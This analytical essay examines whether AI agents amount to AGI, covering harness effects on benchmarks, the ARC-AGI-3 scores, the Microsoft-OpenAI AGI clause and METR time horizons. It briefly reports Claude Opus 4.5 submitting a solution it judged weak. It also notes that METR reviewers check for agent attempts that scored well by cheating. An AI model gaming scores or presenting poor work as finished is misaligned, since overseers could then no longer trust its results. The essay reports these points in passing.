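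This kind of training directly addresses loops and failure to recover. Developers have dealt with lost context mostly through the harness:

| Addition | What it does | Does it change the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on action sequences | Makes successful ways of working more likely | Yes |
| Retained reasoning | Keeps the model's private reasoning available at later steps | No |
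| Context compaction | Replaces a long record with a summary that the model writes | No |
| Memory files | Store notes that the model can read in a later session | No |
| Sub-agents | Give parts of the work to separate runs, each with its own context | No |

The two approaches overlap. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the company trains its models with retained reasoning and summaries, as it runs them in its products. Compaction is a feature of the harness, but how well a model works from its own summaries depends partly on its weights.

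Features can also move from the harness into the model. *ARC-AGI-3* gives step-by-step reasoning as an example. Outside researchers first used it with GPT-3, and OpenAI later built it into o1. The paper predicts that the best and most general harness ideas will also move into the model.

Marcus is therefore right that agents and chatbots run on the same kind of model, and often on the same one. But his description of clumsy tools on top of clumsy tools fits AutoGPT better than a current agent, because AutoGPT's designers could change only the tools around GPT-4. Developers of current agents can also train the model on the work it will do.

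### Keeping the model and changing the harness

Running the same model in several harnesses can show how much the harness contributes. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, cites an earlier result for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software faults. The model scored 33% with little effort to improve its performance and 62.2% with a lot.

Yet a good model doesn't need an elaborate harness. The researchers behind SWE-bench published mini-SWE-agent, a harness whose core is about 100 lines of code and which gives the model a single tool, the command line. Claude Sonnet 4 solved about 65% of the same collection with it in 2025. A year earlier, GPT-4o had solved 33% with the best open-source harness then available, which was much more carefully designed.

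METR (2026) compared its own general harnesses with two commercial ones. Its measure was the length of task, in skilled-human time, that each agent could complete. The harnesses differed quite a lot:

- METR's ReAct harness is the plain loop.
- METR's Triframe harness has the model advise on strategy before each action, propose several actions in parallel and rate them. Only the best-rated action goes ahead.
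- OpenAI's Codex is also a simple loop, with a better tool for editing files.
- Anthropic's Claude Code is a loop that can start sub-agents to search code or plan. Its prompts are much longer than METR's and, like those of Codex, tell the model to keep to-do lists.

Neither commercial harness did significantly better. METR tested the differences by repeatedly resampling its results at random. With Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, close to the 50% expected if the two were equally good. With GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result.

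Some features of the commercial harnesses may not suit unsupervised tests. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help, although no user was present. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once reached the last step of a four-step plan, found that its solution wasn't very good, and submitted it anyway. Companies design these harnesses for people who check in on the work, so the harnesses may be more useful in an office than METR's comparison suggests.

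Starace found larger differences on GAIA after testing five models in three harnesses: ReAct, a version with a separate planner, actor and rater, and a version that wrote a complete plan before acting. Each model attempted 139 questions three times in each harness, although some runs failed for technical reasons. For Claude Opus 4.7 on the medium-difficulty questions, the best harness beat the worst by 28 percentage points, or by 14 if runs spoiled by a software fault are counted as failures. For GPT-5.5, the gap was only 6 points.

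The strongest Anthropic model gained the most from structured harnesses on the harder questions, which didn't support Starace's prediction that stronger models would depend less on the harness. On those questions, the planning harnesses made fewer tool calls than ReAct but recovered from mistakes more often.

Planning probably doesn't account for all of the 28 points. The harnesses differed in their tools as well as their loops, since the ReAct harness had a web browser and the others had a search tool. Starace also switched off the models' reasoning to save money, and a separate planning step may have partly made up for its absence. METR compared harnesses that already worked well. The two experiments suggest that a badly suited harness can waste much of a model's ability, while extra engineering on a good one adds less. It is harder to determine how much each part of a harness contributes.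 Gundlach, Brown and colleagues tried to measure the contribution of harnesses from a public leaderboard, but lacked data detailed enough to separate the parts.

### ARC-AGI-3 and the two scores of GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3, the third version of Chollet's test, replaces the coloured-grid puzzles with small games. The system receives a grid of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. It gets no instructions and has to work out from the results of its actions what the objects do and what counts as winning. Each game has several levels, and the later ones combine rules from the earlier ones. ARC Prize included only games that at least two out of ten members of the public had completed the first time they saw them.

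The score depends on how many actions the system needs. For each completed level it is

level score = (human actions / system's actions)²

with a cap slightly above the human standard, so that one lucky shortcut can't distort the result. Human actions here means the median number that people who finished the level needed. If they needed 10 and the system needed 20, the system gets 25%. ARC Prize stops a system that has used five times as many actions as people, at which point the level would be worth only 4%. Later levels also count for more. In a game with five levels, a system that matches people on the first three, takes twice as many actions on the fourth and fails the fifth scores

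(1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25) / 15 = 47%

A system that scores 62.7% may therefore have finished more than 62.7% of the games, but inefficiently. Reasoning and tool use inside the system don't count as actions, so the test measures how much experience of a game a system needs rather than how much computation.

When the test came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model before Astra, scored 7.8%. OpenAI's engineers examined its attempts and found that the official harness discarded its private reasoning after each action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again every time. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping old text, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%,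 with about a sixth of the output tokens. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it used standardised settings to make comparisons between models fair.

For GPT-6 Astra in September, ARC Prize ran both arrangements. Its Standard harness is the minimal one, in which the model can carry forward only the visible notes it chooses to write. Its Provider Adapter harness uses the features that OpenAI designed for its own models, namely retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores on 55 games that it keeps from the public:

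| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The 99.9% run cost about $19,000, less than the $26,000 for the 62.7% run. With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

The bottom row complicates the usual explanation, that the Provider Adapter helped because it kept the model's private reasoning. With reasoning switched off, there should be little or no private reasoning to keep, but the score still rose from 35.2% to 96.7%. Compaction, or a fuller record of the game, probably accounts for much of the gain. Oddly, Astra did better in the Standard harness with no reasoning than with a little. Perhaps a model that can't reason privately writes more in its visible notes, which the Standard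 harness does keep.

ARC Prize treats 62.7% as the comparable figure because every model gets the same interface. If each company used its own adapter, a difference in scores could come from the adapters instead of the models. With the same interface, the score rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra, which is still a very large improvement. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%.

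ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under these minimal conditions, and it doesn't want to measure the intelligence of the people who design harnesses. It gives the example of a harness that researchers built with a few of the public games in mind. The harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on a version of one game from 0% to 97.1%. On another game, the model scored 0% with or without the harness.

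This objection applies much less to the Provider Adapter. Retained reasoning and compaction are general features that contain no strategies for the games. The people who set the human baseline could also remember what they were thinking a minute earlier. So 62.7% is better for comparing models, and 99.9% is a better guide to what Astra can do in the conditions it was made for. Burnell and colleagues think researchers should test the whole system, which would be a reason to use the 99.9% figure.

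With tools, Astra could do more of the engineering itself. In a separate harness that let it run code, it wrote a small program to navigate one maze-like game, then added others for fighting guards and predicting patrols, and checked their predictions against what happened. Human testers had no such tools, so ARC Prize regards those results as the combined performance of the model and its software. But Astra wrote much of that software during the game, so it is hard to say how much the harness contributed.

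### Many agents or one larger model

A more ambitious claim for agents is that combining many of them is the way to reach AGI. Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, argue that a system of specialised agents has a fundamental mathematical advantage over one ever larger model. Their main derivation goes roughly as follows:

1. Real tasks come in K kinds. An input has D dimensions, but inputs of any one kind vary in only a few of them, at most d.
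2. A single model trained on all kinds has to compromise between them, so it isn't the best possible model for each.
3. With N training examples, the single model's error falls in proportion to N^(−1/D).
4. If a router sends each task to a specialist that learns only that kind, the total error falls in proportion to K × N^(−1/d).
5. Since d is much smaller than D, the specialists eventually do far better.

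Suppose there are 10 kinds of task, 100 dimensions in all, of which 5 matter for each kind, and a billion examples. Ignoring constants, the formulas give an error of 0.81 for the single model and 0.16 for the specialists.

Almost all of this advantage comes from the third step, which leaves out the structure assumed in the first step when it calculates the single model's error. The examples vary in only a few dimensions, whether one network or ten learn from them. Liao and colleagues themselves use a task's low dimension when they estimate the error of a single transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. If the single model in the example can exploit the same structure, the exponential advantage disappears, and the formula gives the model an error of about 0.016, before any allowance for having to learn ten kinds of task.

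The compromise in the second step is also avoidable. It arises when the same weights have to serve conflicting purposes, but when Liao and colleagues compare errors, they assume a model large enough to fit all its training data. Such a model could use different parts for different tasks. Mixture-of-experts networks already do something like this by sending each token to a few of their many sub-networks. Liao and colleagues acknowledge the similarity and reply that agents can also reason over several steps and use tools. But a single model in a loop can do both too.

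The fourth step assumes that the router almost always picks the right specialist. When Liao and colleagues add routing mistakes, they say that the best number of agents lies somewhere between too few and too many. Their bound on the error is

K × C / N^(1/d) + cost of routing mistakes

where C is a constant. They label the first term as decreasing with K, but as printed it increases with K, and so does the second. The formula therefore favours a single agent. More specialists could still help if finer division made each job simpler, so that d fell as K rose, but the formula holds d constant.

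Liao and colleagues may be right about the benefits of dividing work among agents, but their derivation assumes the advantage it is supposed to establish. It also describes specialists with separately trained weights, whereas the sub-agents in a product like Claude Code often run the same model. They admit that existing systems of agents often fail, and blame this largely on poor ways of connecting the agents. That may be correct, but their position is hard to refute because any failure can be blamed on the connections.

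Google's Minecraft experiment is a more concrete example of agents working as a team. Engadget's *Google Gemini 4 agents just beat Minecraft with no human intervention* reports that four agents, all running Google's Gemini 4 Argon, started in a randomly generated world with the goal of defeating the Ender Dragon, the game's final opponent. A player must first gather materials, make tools and armour, find a portal and reach another dimension. Nobody assigned the agents roles or gave them a strategy. They wrote programs to control their characters through Mineflayer, an open-source library, and coordinated through the game's chat and a shared memory.

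They succeeded after 27.23 hours, during which they ran 2,783 programs, exchanged 229 messages and died 605 times. The run cost $810 at what Engadget calls Gemini's list price, or $1,620 at the standard price. The agents settled into different jobs, with one making tools and another collecting food, and they recovered items from dead teammates. The researchers believe this is the first time AI agents have completed the game from start to finish by themselves.

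The run is good evidence that current agents can pursue a goal through thousands of dependent steps, which AutoGPT couldn't do. But the team could carry on after each of its 605 deaths, about one every three minutes, whereas an agent that made serious mistakes with a company's accounts would not get that many chances. Minecraft is also extremely well documented, so Gemini had probably seen detailed instructions for defeating the dragon in its training data, whereas it had not seen the rules of the games in ARC-AGI-3. Engadget mentions no comparison with a single agent given the same time and money, so it is unclear how much using a team helped.

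## 2025: AI companies turn from promising AGI to selling agents

In 2025, agents were the AI industry's main new product, and some of its leaders avoided the term AGI or said it wasn't much use. The companies' statements only partly support the view that they were retreating from AGI by relabelling it as agents, because they kept promising AGI, or something beyond it, while they sold agents.

### The third level of five

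In July 2024 OpenAI showed its employees a scale of progress towards AGI, which Bloomberg reported that week:

1. Chatbots, which can hold a conversation.
2. Reasoners, which solve problems at a human level.
3. Agents, which can spend days acting on a user's behalf.
4. Innovators, which help to invent things.
5. Organizations, which can do the work of a whole organisation.

OpenAI put itself at the first level and close to the second. It had placed agents halfway to its goal six months before it released one, so it seems unlikely that the company thought them up as a substitute after AGI failed to arrive. But the scale did help OpenAI commercially, because the company could announce progress at each level without having to build AGI.

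In *Reflections*, a blog post of January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company was "now confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it" and that the first agents might "join the workforce" that year. He added that OpenAI was starting to aim beyond AGI, at superintelligence. Two weeks later, as rumours of a breakthrough spread on Twitter, he told his followers that OpenAI had not built AGI and would not deploy it the next month.

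Three days later, OpenAI released Operator, an agent that could use a web browser to order groceries or fill in forms. In February it released deep research, which searches the web for several minutes or longer and writes a report, and called it "a significant step toward our broader goal of developing AGI". Anthropic released a first version of its programming agent, Claude Code, the same month, and OpenAI released Codex in May. In July OpenAI combined Operator and deep research into a product called ChatGPT agent, and Altman wrote that watching it work had been a "feel the agi" moment for him.

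Less than a month later, Altman told CNBC that AGI was "not a super useful term". He explained that people used several definitions, and that even one based on how much of the world's work AI can do is flawed because the nature of work keeps changing. The range of definitions in use shows that his objection is sound, though the remark could be read as an excuse, since OpenAI had just released GPT-5 and many users were disappointed. Altman was also still considering what AGI would require. At the launch, he said that GPT-5 still lacked something important, the ability to learn continuously after deployment.

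Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had already turned away from the term "AGI" in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He wrote that he preferred "powerful AI" because "AGI" had gathered science-fiction baggage. His definition is at least as demanding as most definitions of AGI. It requires a system to be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and to act as an agent, working alone on tasks that take hours, days or weeks.

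Mark Zuckerberg said in January 2024 that Meta's goal was to build general intelligence, but in June 2025 he put the company's AI work under a new division called Meta Superintelligence Labs. Microsoft formed its own superintelligence team that November. Superintelligence usually means a system far better than any human, so a company that promises it instead of AGI has set a more ambitious goal. The company may also be avoiding a deadline by which anyone could check its promise, since superintelligence is further off than AGI and no better defined.

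### The AGI clause

AGI was also a term in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft. Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019 and had put in more than $13 billion by October 2025, according to Fortune (2025). In return, it got the right to use OpenAI's technology in its own products. According to OpenAI's website, the company's board would decide when it had attained AGI, and the licence and other commercial terms with Microsoft "only apply to pre-AGI technology". Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, describes the clause as a safeguard for OpenAI's mission that let investors profit from the technology until it became too important for one company to own.

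The clause went through several versions, and each gave the two companies different reasons to say that AGI had or hadn't arrived.

| Terms | Who or what decides | What AGI would change | Who would gain from AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | OpenAI's board | Microsoft gets no rights to the AGI system | OpenAI |
| Added in 2023, as reported | About $100 billion in profit | Microsoft's exclusive rights end | OpenAI, after enormous profits |
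| October 2025 | OpenAI declares it and an expert panel verifies it | Revenue share, exclusivity and access to research methods end | OpenAI, if the panel agreed |
| April 2026 | Nobody | Nothing, because fixed dates apply | Neither, under these terms |

Under the first version, OpenAI had a reason to declare AGI early, or at least to remind Microsoft that it could. Microsoft had a reason to prefer a standard that was hard to meet, and Fortune reports that the company worried about a premature declaration. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the large technology companies, quotes Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as saying in February 2025 that "the real benchmark is: the world growing at 10 percent". He may well have believed that, but the standard also suited Microsoft.

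The $100 billion figure comes from press reports in December 2024; neither company announced it. Huxiu describes it as a second trigger, which the companies added in 2023 because the contract had never made clear what AGI meant. Many people took it instead to be OpenAI's real definition of AGI. A profit test is easier to apply than the charter's wording, but it measures something different, since a company could earn $100 billion from a very good narrow product, or build a general system and give it away. The test also made declaring AGI early much less advantageous, because OpenAI was losing billions of dollars a year.

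In October 2025 the companies agreed that a panel of independent experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI, which had previously been for its board alone to judge. Microsoft took a stake of about 27% in OpenAI, worth around $135 billion according to Fortune, and kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models developed after AGI. Microsoft therefore had much less to lose from AGI. Windows Central's *OpenAI won't sever its ties with Microsoft, even after declaring AGI* reported that Microsoft also won the right to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before AGI was declared, its models would be subject to limits on computation, which OpenAI described as far above the size of the systems then used to train leading models.

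A lot of money still depended on the panel's verdict. Microsoft (2025) announced that OpenAI would keep sharing its revenue until the panel verified AGI. The share was 20%, according to the news report *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*. On annual revenue of $20 billion, that would be $4 billion. Microsoft would also have access to OpenAI's confidential research methods until verification or 2030, whichever came first, according to Glenn Lockwood's notes on the industry. OpenAI thus still had a reason to want AGI to arrive, and Microsoft had a reason to want it to take longer, but neither could decide alone whether it had arrived.

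Altman's remark to CNBC doesn't fit these incentives very well. In August 2025 OpenAI could still gain from declaring AGI, yet he said the term wasn't useful. One possible explanation is that OpenAI was negotiating its restructuring with Microsoft at the time and needed Microsoft's agreement more than it needed the threat of declaring AGI. He may also have meant what he said. The contract is a reason to be careful with both companies' statements about AGI, but it isn't enough to determine which statements were insincere.

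The panel arrangement lasted six months. On 27 February 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI jointly stated that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for verifying it were unchanged. On 27 April they announced that OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The programmer Simon Willison (2026) compared the two statements and concluded that the AGI clause was dead. Microsoft also announced that the total payments would be capped and that it would no longer pay OpenAI a share of its own revenue. Microsoft's licence still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive.

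The most likely reason for the change is commercial. Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that analyses the company, reports that Amazon had said it planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and that OpenAI planned to use large amounts of Amazon's computing capacity. Microsoft had hinted that it might dispute the deal. The new terms let OpenAI sell its products through any cloud provider, and fixed dates gave OpenAI and Microsoft certainty about their income. Neither company had to change its mind about AGI to agree to this, but using the term now had fewer contractual consequences. Huxiu reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, welcomed journalists to the AGI era in September 2026 and noted that the term was no longer tied to the agreement with Microsoft.

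### Three claims inside the relabelling reading

Some people who regard agents as a relabelling mean that companies renamed an old product. Others mean that companies replaced one promise with another, or that the underlying technology stayed the same. Any of these claims could be true without the others.

#### A product renamed

Much of this did happen, as Gartner's complaint about "agent washing" suggests. But the firm's figure of about 130 genuine vendors is only a rough indication, because its June 2025 announcement didn't list the vendors or explain how it counted them. Large companies also changed labels. In late 2024, Microsoft began calling the assistants that customers built with its Copilot Studio software "agents" instead of "copilots".

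Vicent Botti, a Spanish computer scientist, complains of a different renaming. Botti (2025), in *Agentic AI and Multiagentic*, argues that "agentic AI" is a buzzword for the intelligent agents that researchers have studied for decades. He cites a definition by Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings from 1995, in which an agent is a computing system situated in an environment and capable of flexible, autonomous action to meet its design objectives. Researchers wanted such a system to do four things:

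- act without direct human control
- respond to changes in time
- take the initiative towards a goal
- deal with other agents or with people.

Researchers also developed ways for agents to cooperate, including methods for negotiation, auctions and deciding which agents to trust. A standards body began issuing protocols for agent communication in 1996. Botti worries that companies will now spend years rediscovering this work.

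Botti is right about the concept, but this history counts against the claim that "agent" is a new name for AGI. The word had an established and much weaker meaning long before AGI became a commercial slogan. Botti's simplest example of an agent is a thermostat, which senses the temperature and switches the heating on or off. In his diagram of an agent, a box with a question mark sits between perception and action, and a language model is one of several things that could go in it. The programs of the 1990s had this loop of perception and action, but they lacked a component that could handle almost any request in ordinary language. Botti calls the new wave of agents promising.

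#### A promise replaced

The AI Now Institute makes the strongest case that AGI is a sales pitch. It argues that companies keep saying AGI is close because this attracts investment in enormous data centres, persuades governments not to regulate, and distracts from what current models do badly. As a warning, it cites the Strategic Computing Initiative, a 1980s programme in which the American government spent a billion dollars pursuing broad advances in AI. The institute calls the programme a universally acknowledged failure and notes that, like today's AI companies, it relied on more computing power and data.

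However, if the institute is right that AGI is so useful for raising money, we would expect companies to keep promising it to investors while they sell agents to customers, and this is roughly what they have done. In Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, a 2026 interview, Brockman explained OpenAI's plan for a "superapp" combining chat, coding and browsing. He also said that the debate about how far text models can go was over, because "it is going to go to AGI", which suggests that OpenAI had not quietly dropped AGI.

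AI Now's account is less convincing where it suggests that AGI's promoters excuse the faults of today's models by presenting AGI as an entirely new paradigm. Brockman claims nearly the opposite, that the present kind of model will lead to AGI. His claim is easier to test, and OpenAI would find it harder to explain away if progress stopped. Investors' interest in AGI also doesn't show that it is impossible or that it is likely.

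The promise about agents did fail, at least on schedule. Altman had expected the first agents to join the workforce in 2025 and materially change what companies produced, though he wrote only that they "may". By the end of the year, Newport could reasonably ask why this hadn't happened. Turning to agents was a poor strategy for a company that wanted to avoid promises people could check.

John Schulman offers a reason to see the turn to agents as a correction. He co-founded OpenAI, led the training work behind ChatGPT and is now chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines. According to a summary in daily.dev's *ChatGPT co-inventor says chat models were never going to get us to AGI*, he argued in September 2026 that chat had been the wrong frame from the start, because conversation and general intelligence are different abilities and getting better at one doesn't automatically produce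 the other. The summary doesn't quote him, so his own version may be more qualified.

The argument is plausible if "chat" means training a model to give replies that people like, since that training rewards good answers and has little to do with whether a long job gets finished. It is much less plausible as a claim about the underlying language model, because agents run on the same kind of model. OpenAI's scale, which put chatbots at the bottom, is consistent with the first reading. But the argument also makes disappointment too easy to excuse, as anyone could later say the same of agents.

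Schulman's comments on a podcast that month suggest that he wouldn't expect agents to avoid the problem. When Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, asked him what might delay superintelligence, Schulman described a cycle in which a new model amazes people, who say "This is AGI", and then "starts to feel dumb after a month or so". He said this happens because work gets held up wherever the model is weakest, for instance in judgment or in checking its own results, so a model can write far more code than a person without making that person a hundred times more productive.

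#### A technology unchanged

Eric Siegel, a machine-learning consultant and former Columbia University professor, argues in Machine Learning Times' *Agentic AI Is The New Vaporware* that a respectable technical term names either a specific method or a new goal. "Machine learning" names a method, and "autonomous driving" named a goal. In his view "agentic" does neither:

1. Most people who use it aren't referring to any new method. They take an existing language model and hope that it will do more by itself.
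2. Greater autonomy isn't a new goal, because people have always built machines to do work for them.
3. The word therefore makes an old wish sound like a recent breakthrough, and it also implies that the machine has a will of its own.

He cites a study by Carnegie Mellon University and Amazon in which the best systems failed 43% of modest web tasks, such as finding an article on renewable energy at a particular newspaper. He doesn't deny that language models are groundbreaking or that researchers are doing valuable work on autonomy. But he predicts that the share of work machines can do without humans will grow very slowly, and that people will generally have to settle for partial autonomy.

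His second point is true but doesn't show much. People had wanted to fly for centuries, but that had no bearing on whether a particular aeroplane worked. His first point was fair about much of the marketing but already out of date for the leading products, because developers had begun to use a specific method, training models by reinforcement learning on whole sequences of actions.

Comparing OpenAI's 2023 plugins with its 2025 agents helps to separate the effect of the software from that of the model. The plugins let ChatGPT search the web and use outside services, but Brockman later admitted that they "didn't work at all because the models weren't ready", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI cofounder envisions "almost no interface" future where nobody learns software anymore*. The idea of giving ChatGPT tools was much the same in 2025, so if the technology had also stayed the same, the later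 products should have failed in the same way. Brockman has an obvious interest in saying that the models have improved, and The Decoder adds that OpenAI had marketed the plugins confidently too.

Agents' test scores also rose in 2025. OSWorld measures whether a system can do tasks on an ordinary computer, such as editing a spreadsheet or changing a setting. In January OpenAI reported 38.1% for the model behind Operator, compared with 72.4% for people. In September Anthropic reported 61.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a revised version of the test. The revision makes the comparison inexact, and both companies reported their own scores, but the difference is too large to have come from a new label alone.

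The technology improved in 2025 partly by adding skills one area at a time, which is a slower route to general intelligence than optimists had hoped for. 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, describes an early hope that if reasoning models learned to reason well about mathematics and code, the ability might spread to work where nobody can easily check the answer. A senior employee at an AI company told the charity that this had largely not happened, and that he now expected AGI later as a result. According to the charity, any gains in autonomy from Anthropic's newer agents came from training specifically on that kind of task.

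### What customers were paying for

If companies had only changed the label, customers would eventually notice. In June 2025, Gartner's analysts predicted that customers would cancel over 40% of agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear value or poor control of risks. That deadline hasn't passed. The announcement also included a poll of 3,412 people who attended a Gartner webinar that January, in which 19% said their organisation had invested significantly in agents and 42% said it had invested cautiously. The poll didn't measure cancellations, so it doesn't support the forecast. Gartner also predicted that agents would make at least 15% of day-to-day work decisions by 2028, up from none in 2024, so it evidently expected some of them to be useful.

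McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2025*, published that November, found that 23% of respondents' organisations were scaling up their use of agents. Only 39% of respondents reported any effect of AI on earnings. The first figure is about agents and the second about AI in general, so they don't show that agents failed at the companies that adopted them. Still, most respondents didn't report even a small effect on earnings. The survey is weak evidence on whether agents are just renamed chatbots, because a real technology that companies had only started to fit into their work would produce the same pattern.

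The view that "agent" is just a new name for existing products is weakest in programming. Anthropic's own figures put Claude Code's run-rate revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, at over $500 million in September 2025 and over $2.5 billion in February 2026. These figures do not measure profit. But programmers already had chatbots that could write code, many of them cheap or free, and they can usually tell within hours whether a tool saves them work. They would be unlikely to pay so much more for the same product under a new name. Their spending is weaker evidence of general ability, because programming is the field where models can most easily test their own work and AI companies can most easily train them.

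## Early 2026: the claim that long-running agents already are AGI

In January 2026, Sequoia Capital took the success of programming agents as a sign that AGI had arrived. It defines AGI as "the ability to figure things out" and cares less about how a system does this than about whether it does. Its claim therefore depends on how much work agents can finish by themselves and how often they get it right.

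### A shortlist of one

Of its three ingredients, Sequoia thinks the last, iteration, arrived only at the end of 2025, when Claude Code and other programming agents crossed a threshold. Its main example, though, is about recruitment. A founder wants to hire someone to look after relations with outside programmers, who must impress senior engineers and enjoy being on Twitter. The agent proceeds as follows:

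1. It searches LinkedIn for people with the right job title at competing companies and finds hundreds, but titles don't show who is good at the job.
2. It turns to YouTube, finds more than 50 conference speakers and keeps those whose talks drew a strong response.
3. It looks them up on Twitter, where about a dozen have a real following.
4. It checks who has been posting less in the last three months, which might mean that they are losing interest in their present job. Three names remain.
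5. It rules out one who has just changed jobs and one whose own company has just raised money, and drafts an email to the third.

All this takes 31 minutes. Changing the method when job titles turn out to be useless is a real ability that AutoGPT mostly lacked. But people post less on Twitter for many reasons, and the example stops at the draft email. Sequoia doesn't report whether the candidate replied or would have been any good, which a founder paying a recruiter would want to know.

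Sequoia admits that agents invent facts, lose context and "sometimes charge confidently down exactly the wrong path", though it considers these failures increasingly fixable. The essay proposes being able to hire an agent as one test of AGI, and lists products it says already pass, including Harvey for legal work and OpenEvidence for medicine. Sequoia has invested in both companies. Its *AI Ascent 2026* describes an event for founders and researchers that April, where a Sequoia partner advised founders to exploit the gap between what models can do and what large companies use them for. As an investor, Sequoia has good reason to judge correctly which products work, but little reason to use the term "AGI" strictly.

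### The standards people apply to each other

A comment in Nature the next month reached a similar conclusion without giving agents a special role. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, argue roughly as follows:

1. We judge other people to be generally intelligent by what they can do in many different fields, without looking inside their heads.
2. Nobody is free of mistakes or good at everything, so it would be unfair to demand either of a machine.
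3. Current language models do things in many fields that we would take as signs of intelligence in a person.
4. By the same standard, then, the models are generally intelligent.

In a passage quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they conclude that "by reasonable standards" we "have artificial systems that are generally intelligent". Their evidence, according to an excerpt on the news site Briefly, includes gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, help with new proofs, and scientific hypotheses that experiments later confirmed. They also cite a Turing test from March 2025, in which judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they chose the actual people.

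The Turing test is the weakest item on the list. The conversations lasted only five minutes, and the researchers had told GPT-4.5 to play a young person who used slang. Without that instruction, the judges picked it as the human 36% of the time.

*Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a reply in Marcus's newsletter, objects that success on benchmarks doesn't entail general intelligence, because a benchmark tests particular abilities under controlled conditions. This is a good objection to the third step. If a teenager wins a gold medal in mathematics, we can safely assume that she can also remember what happened last week and notice when a shop assistant has misheard her, because in people these abilities usually go together. In a model they may not, so the same achievement can be much weaker evidence of other abilities. Chen and colleagues can answer that their evidence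 comes from many fields, but most of it is still about problems that somebody has stated clearly. The reply also accuses them of confusing ever better approximations of intelligence with intelligence itself, a charge that is hard to assess without a way to tell the two apart.

*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post, criticizes Chen and colleagues for slipping from "general intelligence" to "AGI". The difference matters because OpenAI's charter defines AGI by performance at jobs, and a ten-year-old has general intelligence but couldn't do most jobs. Even if Chen and colleagues are right that the models are more like the ten-year-old than like a pocket calculator, it doesn't follow that the models can do most jobs.

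### Timing people to measure machines

Sequoia's evidence about work comes mainly from METR's time horizon, which Sequoia calls the one exponential curve to bet on. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method, which uses more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

1. METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to do the tasks as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours would give two hours. Where it has no reliable times, METR uses estimates.
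2. An agent attempts each task six times. A program scores the results, and reviewers look for attempts that got a good score by cheating.
3. METR fits a curve to the agent's results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^b)

- t is the length of the task for a person.
- H is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time, its 50% time horizon.
- b describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

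If H is 60 minutes and b is 1, the agent succeeds at 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. The success rate forms an S-shaped logistic curve when plotted against the logarithm of t.

The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete, so an agent with a two-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work for two hours. Agents are usually several times faster than people at tasks they complete. The agent also doesn't have an even chance of completing every two-hour task. METR found that GPT-5, with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always completed about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours. It always failed another third, and its results varied on the rest.

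The blog emptysqua.re points out that METR gave people a limit of eight hours and counted only those who succeeded, which probably makes the human times for hard tasks too short for a typical professional. METR thinks its times are more likely too long, because its contractors started each task without the knowledge of the project that an employee would have. It suggests thinking of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer.

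| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | tested March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The first four values are from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* of January 2026, which used a larger set of tasks. A correction that March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. GPT-5's horizon had been 2 hours 17 minutes on the older set, so changing the tasks alone raised it by more than half. The trend is more trustworthy than any single value. METR originally estimated that horizons doubled about every seven months. *Time Horizon 1.1* gives a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for those since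 2024, and later estimates by the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic are close to four months. From GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, the values in the table doubled about every four and a half months.

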